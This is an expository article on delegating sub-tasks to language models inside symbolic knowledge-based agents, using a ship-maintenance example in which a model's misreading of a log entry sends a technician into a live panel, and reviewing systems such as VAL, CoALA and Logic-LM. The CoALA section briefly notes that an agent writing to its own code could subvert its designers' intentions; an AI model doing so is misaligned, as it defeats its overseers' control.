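# Language models inside symbolic knowledge-based agents: which tasks to delegate and how to contain errors

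## Knowledge-based agents and why language models are added to them

A knowledge-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over a knowledge base, a store of explicit statements about the world. The idea goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program Mycin. Its appeal is still largely that a person can read the statements the agent reasons from and correct any that are wrong. Filling the knowledge base is the hard part, because somebody has to write the statements. In recent years, partly to save that labour, researchers have connected these agents to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. However, language models sometimes produce false statements, and an agent that reasons by fixed rules will use them the same way it uses true ones.

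### Facts, rules and the agent's cycle

Take an agent that looks after the electrical equipment on a ship and issues work orders to technicians. Some of what it needs is plain fact, a statement with no conditions attached: `open(panel3)`, panel 3 is open. The rest is if-then rules, of which two will do here:

```
safe_to_work_on(X)  ←  de_energised(X) ∧ open(X)
may_pull_fuse(X)    ←  safe_to_work_on(X) ∧ holds_blown_fuse(X)
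```

The arrow means "if", the wedge means "and", and X stands for any panel. A panel is safe to work on if it is de-energised and open, and its fuse may be removed if the panel is safe to work on and has a blown fuse.

artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the general form as h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ, where h and each aᵢ are simple statements. A fact is the case m = 0, with nothing after the arrow. (The textbook's language has no variables, so in its terms each line above abbreviates one rule per panel.) Logicians class such rules as Horn rules. The form is deliberately poor: nobody can write in it that either panel 3 or panel 4 is live without settling which. In return, drawing conclusions is cheap.

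The reasoner is the program that draws conclusions. One common method, forward chaining, starts with an empty set of conclusions, then repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions are all in the set and adds what the rule concludes. Facts have no conditions, so the reasoner adds them immediately. The process stops when no rule can add anything new. Each rule fires at most once, and with suitable indexing the running time grows in proportion to the size of the knowledge base. The reasoner's premises are the facts and rules it uses without deriving them.

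An agent wraps this reasoning in a loop. *Logic Based Agents, Propositional Logic* (Pollett, 2022) gives the loop in a few lines of pseudo-code, in which the agent tells the knowledge base what it has just observed, asks it which action to take, and then tells it that the action has happened. Without the last step, the knowledge base would still describe the panel with its old fuse when the next round of reasoning began.

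The ontology is the part of the knowledge base that fixes what the names in these statements mean. It defines the kinds of things there are, their properties and the limits on those properties. In computing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, an ontology concerns what a program assumes to exist for some practical purpose, whereas philosophers use the word for the study of what exists. An ontology for the ship would classify power panels as electrical devices and restrict `de_energised` to things that can carry current. It would normally leave out individual objects such as panel 3. Designers fix the terminology in advance and seldom change it, as artint.info's *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* explains, whereas statements about the particular situation arrive while the agent runs.

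The meaning of `de_energised` matters a good deal. *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), part of the workplace rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations, does not let anyone treat a circuit as de-energised merely because it has been switched off. A qualified person must first verify that the equipment cannot restart, then test the exposed parts with instruments, partly because current can feed back into a circuit from elsewhere. Parts that have not been locked out or tagged count as energised. Let `de_energised(X)` mean that X has met all these requirements. The reasoner has no access to that meaning and would run the same way if the designer had named the property `p17`.

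### When a conclusion follows

The reasoner works on bare symbols, and entailment connects its output to truth. artint.info's *Propositions* defines entailment using interpretations. An interpretation is one way the world could be, and it makes each simple statement either true or false. A model of a knowledge base KB is an interpretation in which every statement in KB is true. (This is the logician's sense of "model" and is unrelated to language models.) KB entails a statement g, written KB ⊧ g, if g is true in every model of KB, meaning that g cannot be false when everything in KB is true.

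Entailment holds or fails whether or not any program runs. What a program can actually derive is a separate matter, written KB ⊢ g, and two properties tie derivation to entailment:

- A reasoner is sound if it derives only what the knowledge base entails: if KB ⊢ g, then KB ⊧ g.
- A reasoner is complete if it derives everything the knowledge base entails: if KB ⊧ g, then KB ⊢ g.

Forward chaining on rules of this kind is both sound and complete. To prove soundness, suppose the procedure added a statement that is false in some model of KB, and take the first such statement. The conditions of the rule that produced it were added earlier, so they are all true in that model. The rule then has true conditions and a false conclusion, which is impossible because every rule in KB is true in every model of KB. The proof of completeness uses the interpretation in which everything the procedure derived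 is true and everything else is false. This is a model of KB, because if a rule had true conditions and a false conclusion in it, the procedure would have added that conclusion. Any statement KB entails is true in every model of KB, including this one, so the procedure must have derived it.

Both guarantees are relative to the knowledge base. A complete reasoner finds everything that follows from it, which may be far less than everything that is true. If the knowledge base contains nothing about panel 4, the reasoner will answer "no" when asked whether the panel is open, but this means only that the statement does not follow. An agent that concluded from this "no" that panel 4 is closed would be making a further assumption.

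### The knowledge bottleneck

All this machinery depends on someone having written the ontology and the rules. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, use the established term "knowledge bottleneck" for the labor of writing these by hand. Their own system, OntoAgent, illustrates the problem. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning a general design for agents that perceive, reason and act. Its ontology took three decades to build and holds about 9,000 concepts with an average of 16 properties each. A lexicon of about 30,000 English word senses connects words to those concepts.

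The entry for the verb *bake* shows why entries take time to write. Someone has to pick the concept PREPARE-FOOD, record that the grammatical subject is the one doing the preparing and the object is the thing prepared, narrow that thing from any foodstuff to baked goods, and name the oven as the instrument. Inheritance saves some of this effort. A concept placed under DEVICE automatically inherits everything the ontology records about devices, such as that they are typically made of metal. But a concept in the wrong place inherits the wrong properties just as easily.

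Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic, ran into the same difficulties on a larger scale. Lenat's article *CYC* (1995) reports that a person-century of work since 1984 had produced roughly 100,000 general concepts and about a million handcrafted axioms. That is around 10,000 axioms per person-year, a respectable rate but slow for the size of the task. The work also continues after the entries are written, because designers can rarely foresee every distinction a system will later need, and the sources they draw on often classify things differently.

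Researchers tried for a long time to automate the job. Nirenburg and colleagues judge that machine-readable dictionaries, annotated texts and machine learning brought only moderate success. In *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023) similarly conclude that work on agents that learn from experience or human instruction made progress, but did not make it routine to acquire knowledge at scale with little effort.

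### What a language model offers, and what it lacks

Language models are appealing because they cover far more topics than any curated knowledge base. Kirk and colleagues regard them as a rich source that largely takes little effort to use, and from which an agent could extend what it knows about its tasks. For example, a language model can usually supply on request the fact that a replacement fuse should have the same amperage rating as the old one, so nobody has to enter it in advance.

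A language model also copes with free wording, which symbolic systems have always handled badly. *Querying the User* (artint.info) points out that people who use a knowledge-based system know neither which facts are relevant nor which vocabulary to use. One traditional remedy is for the system to ask yes-or-no questions in its own terms, such as "Is up_s2 true?" This works when the user is at a terminal, but not for a logbook that technicians wrote for one another. If one technician writes that the cover is off and another that the door has been left hanging, a language model can turn both remarks into `open(panel3)`.

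Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, gave ChatGPT a written description of a busy street with a clock tower in the background and asked for symbolic facts. Most of the output was reasonable, such as that the street has shops and the tower has a clock face. But ChatGPT also placed the tower to one side of the street, which was not in the description. They call the result "not entirely accurate", but their design still stores such facts in working memory, where the agent's other modules can use them. This was one demonstration with a 2023 model, so it gives no error rate, especially for current models. It does show the kind of error to expect, which is a well-formed, believable fact that the source text does not support.

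Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, say the problem arises because language models are trained to produce outputs that are "plausible, but not necessarily correct". Kirk and colleagues give the example of a household robot putting away a can of beans. The cupboard and the pantry are both plausible places, but the owner of a given house probably wants one of them, and the robot cannot tell which from general knowledge about kitchens. The model's knowledge also comes largely from uncurated web text, so the origin of any particular statement is unknown and some statements will conflict.

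Language models have improved at reasoning since Romero and colleagues rated them low on it in 2023, so there is some force to the claim that the symbolic part of an agent is now the weaker reasoner. The better argument for keeping an explicit knowledge base is that its errors can be found and corrected. When a language model produces a falsehood, Nirenburg and colleagues argue, there is no stored statement or reasoning trace to inspect and repair, because the error is spread over millions of parameters. They conclude that language models "cannot serve as repositories of knowledge" for such agents, though they do use one to propose new entries for OntoAgent's lexicon and ontology.

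For a knowledge-based agent, knowledge is a statement about the agent's own situation, written in the agent's own vocabulary. Someone can check where the statement came from, and can find and delete it. A language model's output does not automatically have any of these properties. But once a line of that output is in the knowledge base, the reasoner treats it like any other line, because a fact such as `open(panel3)` is the same string whether a sensor or a language model supplied it.

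### Panel 3

A language model turns entries in a ship's maintenance log into facts. At two in the afternoon, it reads the entry "Panel 3 was due to be de-energised at noon" and writes `de_energised(panel3)`. The entry records only a planned shutdown, but the model has written that the panel is already de-energised. Suppose the shutdown was delayed and panel 3 is still live.

The knowledge base also receives two true facts. A door sensor supplies `open(panel3)`, and a technician who has looked at the fuse reports `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)`. With the two rules given earlier, the knowledge base now has five premises, and forward chaining proceeds as follows.

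| Step | Statement added | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `de_energised(panel3)` | fact from the language model |
| 2 | `open(panel3)` | fact from the door sensor |
| 3 | `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)` | fact from the technician |
| 4 | `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` | first rule, from steps 1 and 2 |
| 5 | `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` | second rule, from steps 3 and 4 |

The agent queries its knowledge base for what to do, concludes that the fuse may be removed, and issues the order, which leads a technician to reach into a live panel.

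Steps 4 and 5 contain no mistake. The fuse may be pulled in every interpretation that makes all five premises true, so the knowledge base entails the conclusion and a sound reasoner is right to derive it. But the language model's fact is false of the actual ship, so the ship is not one of those interpretations. Without that fact the entailment disappears, because the remaining premises are also true in an interpretation where panel 3 is open, holds a blown fuse and is live, which is the real situation. The ontology does not expose the error either, because panel 3 is a power panel, power panels can be de-energised, and the false fact respects every limit on the property.

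Even if the crew had cut the power at noon as planned, `de_energised(panel3)` would still be false in the sense the rules need, because nobody would yet have locked the switch or tested the circuits. The fuse-replacement instructions that Nirenburg and colleagues use as their test text begin by telling the reader to verify that the panel is de-energised. If someone had cut the power, locked the switch and tested the circuits without recording it, the order to pull the fuse would have been safe only by luck, because the log entry would have been no better as evidence.

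A sound procedure produces a false answer only when some premise in the proof is false, and artint.info's *Knowledge-Level Debugging* uses this fact to find the false premise. A person looks at the rule behind the wrong conclusion, identifies which of its conditions is false, and then does the same for the rule behind that condition. Here the path runs from `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` to `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` to `de_energised(panel3)`, which has no conditions, so the search ends there. The person must know the state of the panel, because the reasoner has only the knowledge base, which is what is being checked.

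## The roles a language model can play, and what makes a role safe to delegate

In the panel 3 example, the language model's only job was to turn log entries into facts, and that was enough to send a technician into a live panel. A language model can do several other jobs inside an agent, some much more dangerous than others. If it words a status report badly, somebody asks again, but if it writes a bad rule, the agent reasons from that rule every day until somebody finds it. We can compare the jobs by asking what the model may write to, how long the result stays in use, and who can overrule it.

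### Six roles

Working memory is the part of the knowledge base that describes the current situation. Admission is the decision to let a proposed statement into the knowledge base.

| Role | Example on the ship | What the model writes to | How long the result lasts | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator of input and output | turns a log entry into `open(panel3)`, or a conclusion into English | working memory, or a message to the crew | until the situation changes or someone corrects it | the agent's checks on the way in, the reader on the way out |
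| Source of knowledge at run time | gives the rating a new fuse needs | the answer to one query | one decision, unless the agent saves the answer | the agent, which can test or ignore the answer |
| Author of stored knowledge | drafts a new rule or ontology entry | the knowledge base | until someone deletes it | whoever controls admission |
| Generator of candidate plans | proposes an order for the day's repairs | a list of candidates | until the agent picks or drops the plan | a program that tests plans |
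| Judge of a condition | answers whether two log entries report the same fault | a yes or no inside the agent's procedure | one step, though the action that follows may last | often nobody |
| Controller of the agent | picks each next action | the action itself, and usually memory as well | as long as the action's effects | only the limits that programmers put around it |

Even translation, which seems the humblest of these roles, can lose part of the meaning when the output has the right form. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) gave ChatGPT a recipe for scrambled eggs and asked it to rewrite the recipe using twelve command forms that a kitchen robot's agent could follow. By the third attempt nearly every line fitted the forms, but the recipe's pinch of salt had become two commands, to pick up the salt and to put it down in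 the bowl. A robot that followed them literally might leave the whole salt container in the eggs.

Kirk and colleagues built a household agent that uses a language model as a source of knowledge at run time. Suppose the agent is tidying a kitchen, sees a mug in the dish rack and has no goal for it. It fills in a prompt template with the task, the room and the object, adds a few worked examples, and queries the model for a goal. It parses the answer, tests it, and acts on it if it passes. Afterwards the agent reviews what it did and compiles the steps into a permanent rule, which it uses next time instead of querying the model. If that one answer was wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake.

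Kirk and colleagues call this method direct extraction, because the agent itself queries the model when it needs something. They distinguish it from indirect extraction, in which a separate process collects model output in a knowledge store that the agent consults later, and from direct encoding, in which the output goes straight into the agent's memories, for example as program code. They preferred direct extraction because an agent that knows what it is missing can ask a precise question, while nobody can foresee every need when filling a store in advance. However, the agent must then assess the answers itself.

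The three methods also leave different amounts of time for review. With indirect extraction, a person can review the store before any agent reads from it. With direct extraction, the only checks are the agent's own tests and its questions to the user. With direct encoding, the agent can use the output without interpreting it first, so it runs generated code with any mistakes it contains.

Rules are particularly demanding to write because one rule applies to many cases. Romero and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a rule for ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, that would restrict a search for bus routes when it is snowing and traffic is heavy. The rule captured the intention, but it set two of its values in a place where they were redundant, which was harmless. They also pointed out that it is unclear how a model could keep a large collection of such rules consistent, which is a harder problem.

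A model that only generates candidate plans has much less power, because its plans have no effect until something accepts them. LLM-Modulo, a planning design that pairs a language model with external checkers, relies on this. Using a model as a judge is riskier than it looks, because its yes-or-no output leaves little to inspect and the agent may act on it at once.

### Which part is in charge

Decision authority is the power to issue an action without another component's consent. Designers disagree about whether a language model should have it.

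*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes CoALA, a framework that puts the language model at the core of the agent. A CoALA agent has a working memory and up to three long-term memories: episodic (what has happened to the agent), semantic (facts about the world) and procedural (how to do things, including the agent's own code). In each cycle, the agent retrieves what it needs, uses the model to reason about it, proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, and carries one out. The model's reasoning replaces the hand-written rules of older architectures, and most of what the agent stores is plain text.

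Sumers and colleagues recommend using ordinary program code "sparingly", mainly for general methods that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as searching through alternatives. They rightly argue that code is easy to inspect but fails in situations its author did not foresee, which a language model can often handle. Their case has become stronger since 2023, as models have improved.

CoALA restrains the model chiefly by limiting what it may write. In one example, a shopping assistant can read and write its record of past conversations but can only read the inventory and its own code. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing to the other memories, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. These limits bound the damage a model can do, but they do not require an action to follow from the agent's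 knowledge. ReAct, one of the agents the paper analyses, reasons once in each cycle and then acts, with no separate step to evaluate the action.

Lindes and Skiker propose the opposite arrangement for their kitchen robot. An agent built on Soar, a symbolic cognitive architecture, controls the robot and coordinates everything else. The language model translates and supplies general knowledge when the agent queries it. The agent can compare an answer with its knowledge of this kitchen, or ask the human to confirm it before acting. HARMONIC, a robot architecture related to OntoAgent, also keeps decisions in the symbolic part.

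Keeping the symbolic part in charge lets designers check the language model's output before the agent acts on it, but they still have to build the check. The ship's maintenance agent had this arrangement, but nothing tested the language model's fact before the reasoner used it. Checking the model's output before it leads to an order matters more than which component issues the order.

### Four conditions for safe delegation

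The argument for handing a sub-task to a language model has four premises:

1. **Check:** a procedure more reliable than the model can test the model's output.
2. **Scope:** the test covers everything that the resulting action depends on.
3. **Fallback:** the agent has something acceptable to do when the output fails the test.
4. **Undo:** someone can notice and reverse the effects of a mistake that passes.

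If all four hold, a mistake either fails the test, in which case the agent uses its fallback, or passes, in which case someone reverses it. In both cases the mistake costs time and does no lasting harm. The cost is easy to write down. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that pass the test, and r the share of right outputs that fail it. Let F be the cost of falling back and U the cost of undoing a mistake. The average cost per output is then

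e·m·U + [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)r]·F

The first term covers mistakes that get through, and the second covers every rejection, including rejections of good output. Even a mediocre test is enough when U is the loss from restarting a video game, but when U is the harm from an electrocution, which nobody can undo, e·m has to be practically zero, and improving the model alone is unlikely to achieve that.

**Check.** A model can be useful even when the agent has a more reliable procedure for checking its output, because testing an output is sometimes much easier than producing it. Finding an order for forty repairs that respects every constraint can take a long search, but confirming that a proposed order respects them takes one pass down the list. When checking is as hard as producing, an agent with a reliable checker has no need for the model. For example, checking whether `de_energised(panel3)` is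 a fair reading of a log entry requires reading the entry, which was the model's task.

Matters of preference are even less safe to delegate, because the agent can't check them by itself. Kirk and colleagues require that the agent be able to interpret a model's answer, connect it to objects in the current situation, and carry it out with the body it has, and that the answer match what the user wants. The agent can test the first three requirements by itself. In an experiment where it learned to tidy a kitchen with 35 objects, more than 70% of the model's responses failed at least one of those three. (The group mostly used GPT-3, a much older model. A fuller version of their test-and-retry routine is called STARS.) But even a better model or program can't work out where a particular owner wants the can of beans. Only the user can check that, so the agent has to ask or remember an earlier answer,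 and users have limited patience for questions.

A common way to make a model's output safe is to restrict it to a closed list of options. This prevents the agent from receiving an object that does not exist, but it can still receive the wrong one. Lindes and Skiker tested this with ten descriptions of cabinets and drawers in a simulated kitchen, such as "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave". In August 2025, they gave ChatGPT a graph showing which objects were next to which and asked for the number of the object each description meant. They tried eight versions of the prompt, which produced 80 answers. By a count of their results, 25 answers were wrong, but each was the number of a real object in the kitchen, so checking whether the answer was on the list would not have caught any of these errors.

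ChatGPT had the most trouble with the cabinet to the left of the microwave. In five of the eight versions, it picked the second cabinet to the right instead. Two of those five gave directions as coordinates without saying which way the axis ran, so the model could only guess. But another used the words "left" and "right". Without the two ambiguous versions, 18 of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, nearly the same rate as with them included.

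Lindes and Skiker suggest having the model only translate "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave" into an instruction to start at the microwave and move left twice. The agent would then follow those steps in its own graph, so the model would not have to count. Unpublished experiments by Lindes's group in another domain look promising, but the translation could still be wrong. Even a test that covers every condition the designers wrote down can miss one they did not think of, because no one can list everything an action depends on.

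**Fallback.** SOFAI, the subject of *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, has a good fallback. In its planning version, a language model trained on planning problems proposes a plan, and a validation program simulates the plan and calculates what share of the goals it achieves. If the share is too low, a conventional symbolic planner takes over. But a fallback tends to be weakest on hard problems, where designers most want help from a model. One of the planners used in SOFAI could not find plans in time in two of the six test domains. When there is too little time to run the planner, SOFAI returns the model's plan if it reaches a minimum score. If a designer sets that minimum below 100%, the agent may go ahead with a plan that achieves only some of its goals.

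Doing nothing is often the easiest fallback, and on the ship it is usually the right one, since an agent in doubt should treat the panel as live. But an agent that withholds every order it is unsure about may leave a fire pump without power.

**Undo.** Relying on undo is risky partly because some effects are permanent, and partly because people can only reverse a mistake they have noticed. A silent error, one that passes every check and raises no alarm, gives nobody a reason to undo it. Storing an error makes it harder to notice. After the household agent has compiled a wrong answer into a rule, the original query is long past and the rule looks like any other. Sumers and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had studied how language agents add to their memories far more than how they modify or delete what is there.

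### The conditions applied to eight sub-tasks

For the ship's maintenance agent, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Sub-task | Is there a better check? | Does it cover what matters? | Fallback | Can someone undo a mistake? | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a reply | A program can compare names and numbers with the conclusion | Not always: it may miss a lost "not" | A fixed template | Yes, unless the reader has already acted | Yes, but use templates for safety messages |
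| Splitting an instruction into steps | The person who gave it | Yes, if that person sees the steps | Ask for simpler wording | Yes, before work starts | Yes |
| Finding the panel a phrase refers to | The reasoner, using a map of the ship | Only if the phrase was translated correctly | Ask the speaker | Yes, before work starts | The translation only |
| Supplying a fuse rating | The manufacturer's data sheet | Yes, for that model of fuse | Look it up | Yes, before the fuse goes in | As a suggestion |
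| Proposing an order of repairs | A plan validator | Only the constraints someone wrote down | A symbolic planner | Yes, before work starts | Yes |
| Writing a safety rule | Review by an expert | Only the cases the expert considers | Keep the existing rules | The rule is easy to delete, its consequences are not | As a draft only |
| Reporting that a panel is de-energised | An instrument test and a look at the locks and tags | Yes, if done in full | Treat the panel as live | Not once someone touches it | No |
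| Authorising removal of a fuse | The reasoner, using tested premises | Only as well as the rules do | Withhold the order | No | No |

The sixth and eighth rows differ because an expert has time to read a draft rule, whereas a model that authorises a fuse removal acts before anyone can check the decision. This difference matters even though a draft rule can eventually authorise a great many removals.

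The answers also depend more on the setting than on the linguistic skill involved. "Due to be de-energised" is no harder to read correctly than an instruction to cook an onion, but misreading it could kill a technician, while misreading the cooking instruction in the system described next could at worst spoil a soup in a video game.

### VAL: delegating only small choices

The Verbal Apprentice Learner, or VAL, learns tasks from typed instructions. Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, report both its design and a test with users. VAL stores what it learns as a hierarchical task network, a tree in which each task breaks down into smaller ones until it reaches basic actions that the environment already provides. Ordinary code runs the learning procedure and calls a GPT model for seven narrow jobs. For each instruction, the procedure goes as follows:

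1. `segmentGPT` splits the instruction into steps, puts them in order and replaces words such as "it" with what they refer to.
2. For each step, `mapGPT` picks a matching action from those VAL already knows, or reports that there is none.
3. If there is a match, `groundGPT` picks the objects the action applies to.
4. `verbalizeGPT` turns the result back into English, and `paraphraseGPT` judges whether this means the same as the user's step. If it does, the program adds the action to the plan.
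5. If there was no match, or the meanings differ, `nameGPT` names a new action and the program asks the user how to do it. It then runs the whole procedure again on the explanation. Finally, `genGPT` chooses which objects in the new definition should become variables, and the program stores the definition.

Suppose a user asks VAL to cook an onion. VAL has no procedure for cooking, so it prompts the user for the steps, which are to get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. It has no procedure for getting an onion either, so it prompts again, and the user tells it to go to the onion and press the space bar. VAL can already perform those two actions, so this branch is finished. If `genGPT` makes the onion a variable, VAL can later get a tomato without further instruction.

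VAL doesn't use GPT to carry out a task it has learned, because the stored tree already contains every step. When Lawley and MacLellan gave the whole task to a language model instead, it often invented actions, such as washing a knife in a game that has no washing.

An earlier version called GPT-3 only to parse instructions and to match actions. In *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT*, Lawley and MacLellan (2023) showed that it could reproduce five tasks that a previous system had learned with a conventional parser. An author supplied the only dialogue, so the test showed that the method could work but not how often it would.

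The later study had twelve participants, all experienced programmers. Each taught VAL to make and serve onion soup in Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game, starting from two basic actions: moving to an object and pressing the space bar. Seven participants used GPT-3.5 and five used GPT-4, both now several generations old. VAL prompted participants to confirm or correct the model's choices as it went, and the success rates below come from their responses.

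| Subroutine | Success rate |
|---|---|
| `segmentGPT` (splits instructions) | 93% |
| `mapGPT` (matches actions) | 82% with GPT-3.5, 97% with GPT-4 |
| `groundGPT` (picks objects) | 88% |
| `genGPT` (picks variables) | 81% |
| `verbalizeGPT` and `paraphraseGPT` together (filter matches) | accepts 79% of good matches, rejects 99% of bad ones |
| `nameGPT` (names new actions) | not measured |

Although each rate is fairly high, VAL handles a step correctly only if it gets several of these choices right. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of splitting, matching and grounding a step correctly would be about 67% with GPT-3.5 and 79% with GPT-4. Consistent with this, ten of the twelve users pressed the undo button, with a median of six times each. Even so, nine taught VAL the entire task, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one completed no part of it.

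The filter is a language model that checks a language model's matches. It was not used during the sessions, because users confirmed every match themselves, but Lawley and MacLellan worked out what it would have decided. At GPT-3.5's success rate, 820 of every 1,000 matches would be correct and 180 would be wrong. The filter would accept 648 of the correct matches and about 2 of the wrong ones. VAL would then ask the user to explain the other 350 steps, although it had already matched 172 of them correctly. At GPT-4's success rate, assuming that the filter performs equally well, fewer than one wrong match per 1,000 would get through. VAL would ask the user about 233 steps, but it would already have matched 204 of them correctly, so most of the interruptions would be false alarms.

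Lawley and MacLellan estimate that the filter could remove about four fifths of the requests to confirm a match. The calculation above gives 65% with GPT-3.5 and 77% with GPT-4. Either reduction would help, because many participants found the requests tedious. VAL required confirmation again even when a user repeated a command as simple as "press space". Users who have approved the same harmless match many times may also stop reading the requests, which makes the check less reliable than it appears.

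VAL meets the four conditions unusually well. The user knows what the instruction meant and can see each choice. VAL can always prompt the user for an explanation. The undo button restores both the game and VAL's knowledge to their state at the previous prompt. The clearest gap was in the fallback. In two sessions, the system crashed because GPT returned a malformed string that the program could not handle.

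The undo button works so well because the kitchen is simulated. VAL sends each basic action to the game as soon as it learns it, because early testers were confused when VAL waited until it had learned the whole task. On the ship, an agent that did the same would pull the fuse before the instructions were complete.

### Proof checking, where the test is almost complete

Mathematics is now the clearest example of a job that a model can do without anyone having to trust it. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines can write theorems and proofs, and its checker tests every step. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The theorem settles a question from 1979 by showing that certain polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's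 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's version ran to 440,000 lines.

Proof search satisfies nearly all the conditions for safe delegation. The checker examines every inference and is far more reliable than any model. A failed proof changes nothing outside the computer, so the model can try again. Even a model that was wrong 999 times out of 1,000 would be useful if there were enough compute for the attempts.

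Lean cannot test whether the theorem it has checked is the one people meant. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two proofs, calls this a blind spot, because the formal statement might leave out an assumption or change a definition, and a person has to read it to find out. If someone had accidentally defined VP to contain no polynomials, VP would differ from VNP for a trivial reason, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof that did not settle the intended question.

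The part that needs reading is small, however. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, in another release of Lean-checked results, a reader checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard divides the work the same way. New problems go through careful review before they enter the benchmark, and a program verifies the solutions.

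For the maintenance agent, the line `de_energised(panel3)` is like the statement of a theorem. The reasoner can guarantee that its conclusions follow from the line, but not that the line matches the log entry or that the entry was true. Mathematicians can read twelve statements carefully and then rely on them indefinitely, but the ship's crew writes new log entries on every watch, and a panel that was de-energised at noon may be live by two o'clock.

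## Translating language into logic: correct form and faithful meaning

A program can check that a formula written by a language model follows the grammar of logic and uses names in the agent's vocabulary. Checking that the formula means the same as its source sentence is much harder. The false fact about panel 3 passed the first two checks, but it did not mean the same as its source sentence.

### A rule and its converse

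Suppose the ship's safety manual contains the line "No fuse may be pulled unless its panel is de-energised." First-order logic can express it, using symbols for "for every" (∀), "there is" (∃), "if … then" (→) and "not" (¬). A correct translation is

∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → de_energised(X))

In words: for every panel X, if a technician may pull the fuse in X, then X is de-energised. A good translation has three properties:

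- **Form:** it parses, meaning that it obeys the grammar of the formal language.
- **Vocabulary and types:** it uses only names from the agent's ontology, each with the right number and kind of arguments.
- **Meaning:** it is true in exactly the situations in which the sentence is true.

| Candidate | Form | Vocabulary and types | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → de_energised(X)` | wrong: a bracket is missing | – | – |
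| `∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → power_off(X))` | right | wrong: the ontology has no `power_off` | – |
| `∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → de_energised(logbook))` | right | wrong: a logbook carries no current | – |
| `∀X (de_energised(X) → may_pull_fuse(X))` | right | right | wrong |
| `∀X (may_pull_fuse(X) → de_energised(X))` | right | right | right |

The formula in the fourth row is the converse of the correct one, with the arrow running the other way. To prove that two formulas differ in meaning, it is enough to find a countermodel, which is an interpretation that makes one true and the other false. If panel 3 is the only panel on the ship, there are four interpretations to try:

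| Panel 3 is | May a technician pull its fuse? | Correct formula | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| live | no | true | true |
| live | yes | **false** | **true** |
| de-energised | no | **true** | **false** |
| de-energised | yes | true | true |

The second and third rows are both countermodels. In the second, a technician may pull a fuse from a live panel, which the manual forbids but the converse allows. In the third, the panel is off but nobody may pull the fuse, perhaps because the panel is still shut. The manual allows this, but the converse rules it out, because under the converse a technician may pull the fuse whenever the power is off.

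Even the correct formula can do harm if the agent misuses it. Because it has the form of an if-then rule, a forward-chaining reasoner could infer from a permission to pull the fuse that the panel is off. The designer has to store the formula as a constraint that the agent's conclusions must satisfy, separate from the rules that produce new facts.

### Translate, then solve

The usual way to combine a language model with a reasoner is to have the model translate a problem and a solver work out the answer. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave the pattern its standard form:

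1. A prompt describes the formal language and gives a few worked examples. The language model then writes the premises and the question as formulas.
2. A solver, such as a theorem prover, determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or neither.
3. A fixed rule or the language model turns the result back into English.
4. If the solver could not run the formulas, the program sends its error message back to the model, which tries again.

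On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural English, GPT-4 answered 78.9% correctly by translating them into logic, before any repair, compared with 70.6% when it reasoned step by step in English.

The repair loop in step 4 fixed many errors of form, raising the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that would run from 79.9% to 85.8%, or about 12 more of the 204 problems. But among the translations that ran, the share that gave the right answer was 80.4% before repair and 79.9% after. One in five still gave a wrong answer, and because those translations ran, they produced no error message to guide a repair. Pan and colleagues note that a valid representation is not necessarily a correct one. In one problem, for example, GPT-4 mixed up "below" and "above" and wrote Dan > Eve, a valid constraint that states the wrong order.

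Some apparent errors of meaning are gaps, where each formula is defensible on its own but together they leave out something the conclusion needs. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used the same division of labour and classified the failures. One problem included the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry had read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry had gained knowledge because no formula stated that Harry was a person. In another problem, the model combined three facts about a man into the single name `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover could not tell that he was German.

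Besides error messages, the solver used in *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) could report that the formulas contradicted each other or allowed several answers. Either report suggests a faulty translation, so the system can abstain. These checks help, but they offer little protection to an agent whose knowledge base contains only facts and if-then rules of the kind introduced earlier. Such a knowledge base can never contradict itself, because all its facts and rules hold when every simple statement is true. The solver would therefore not flag the error if a translation added the converse of the fuse rule.

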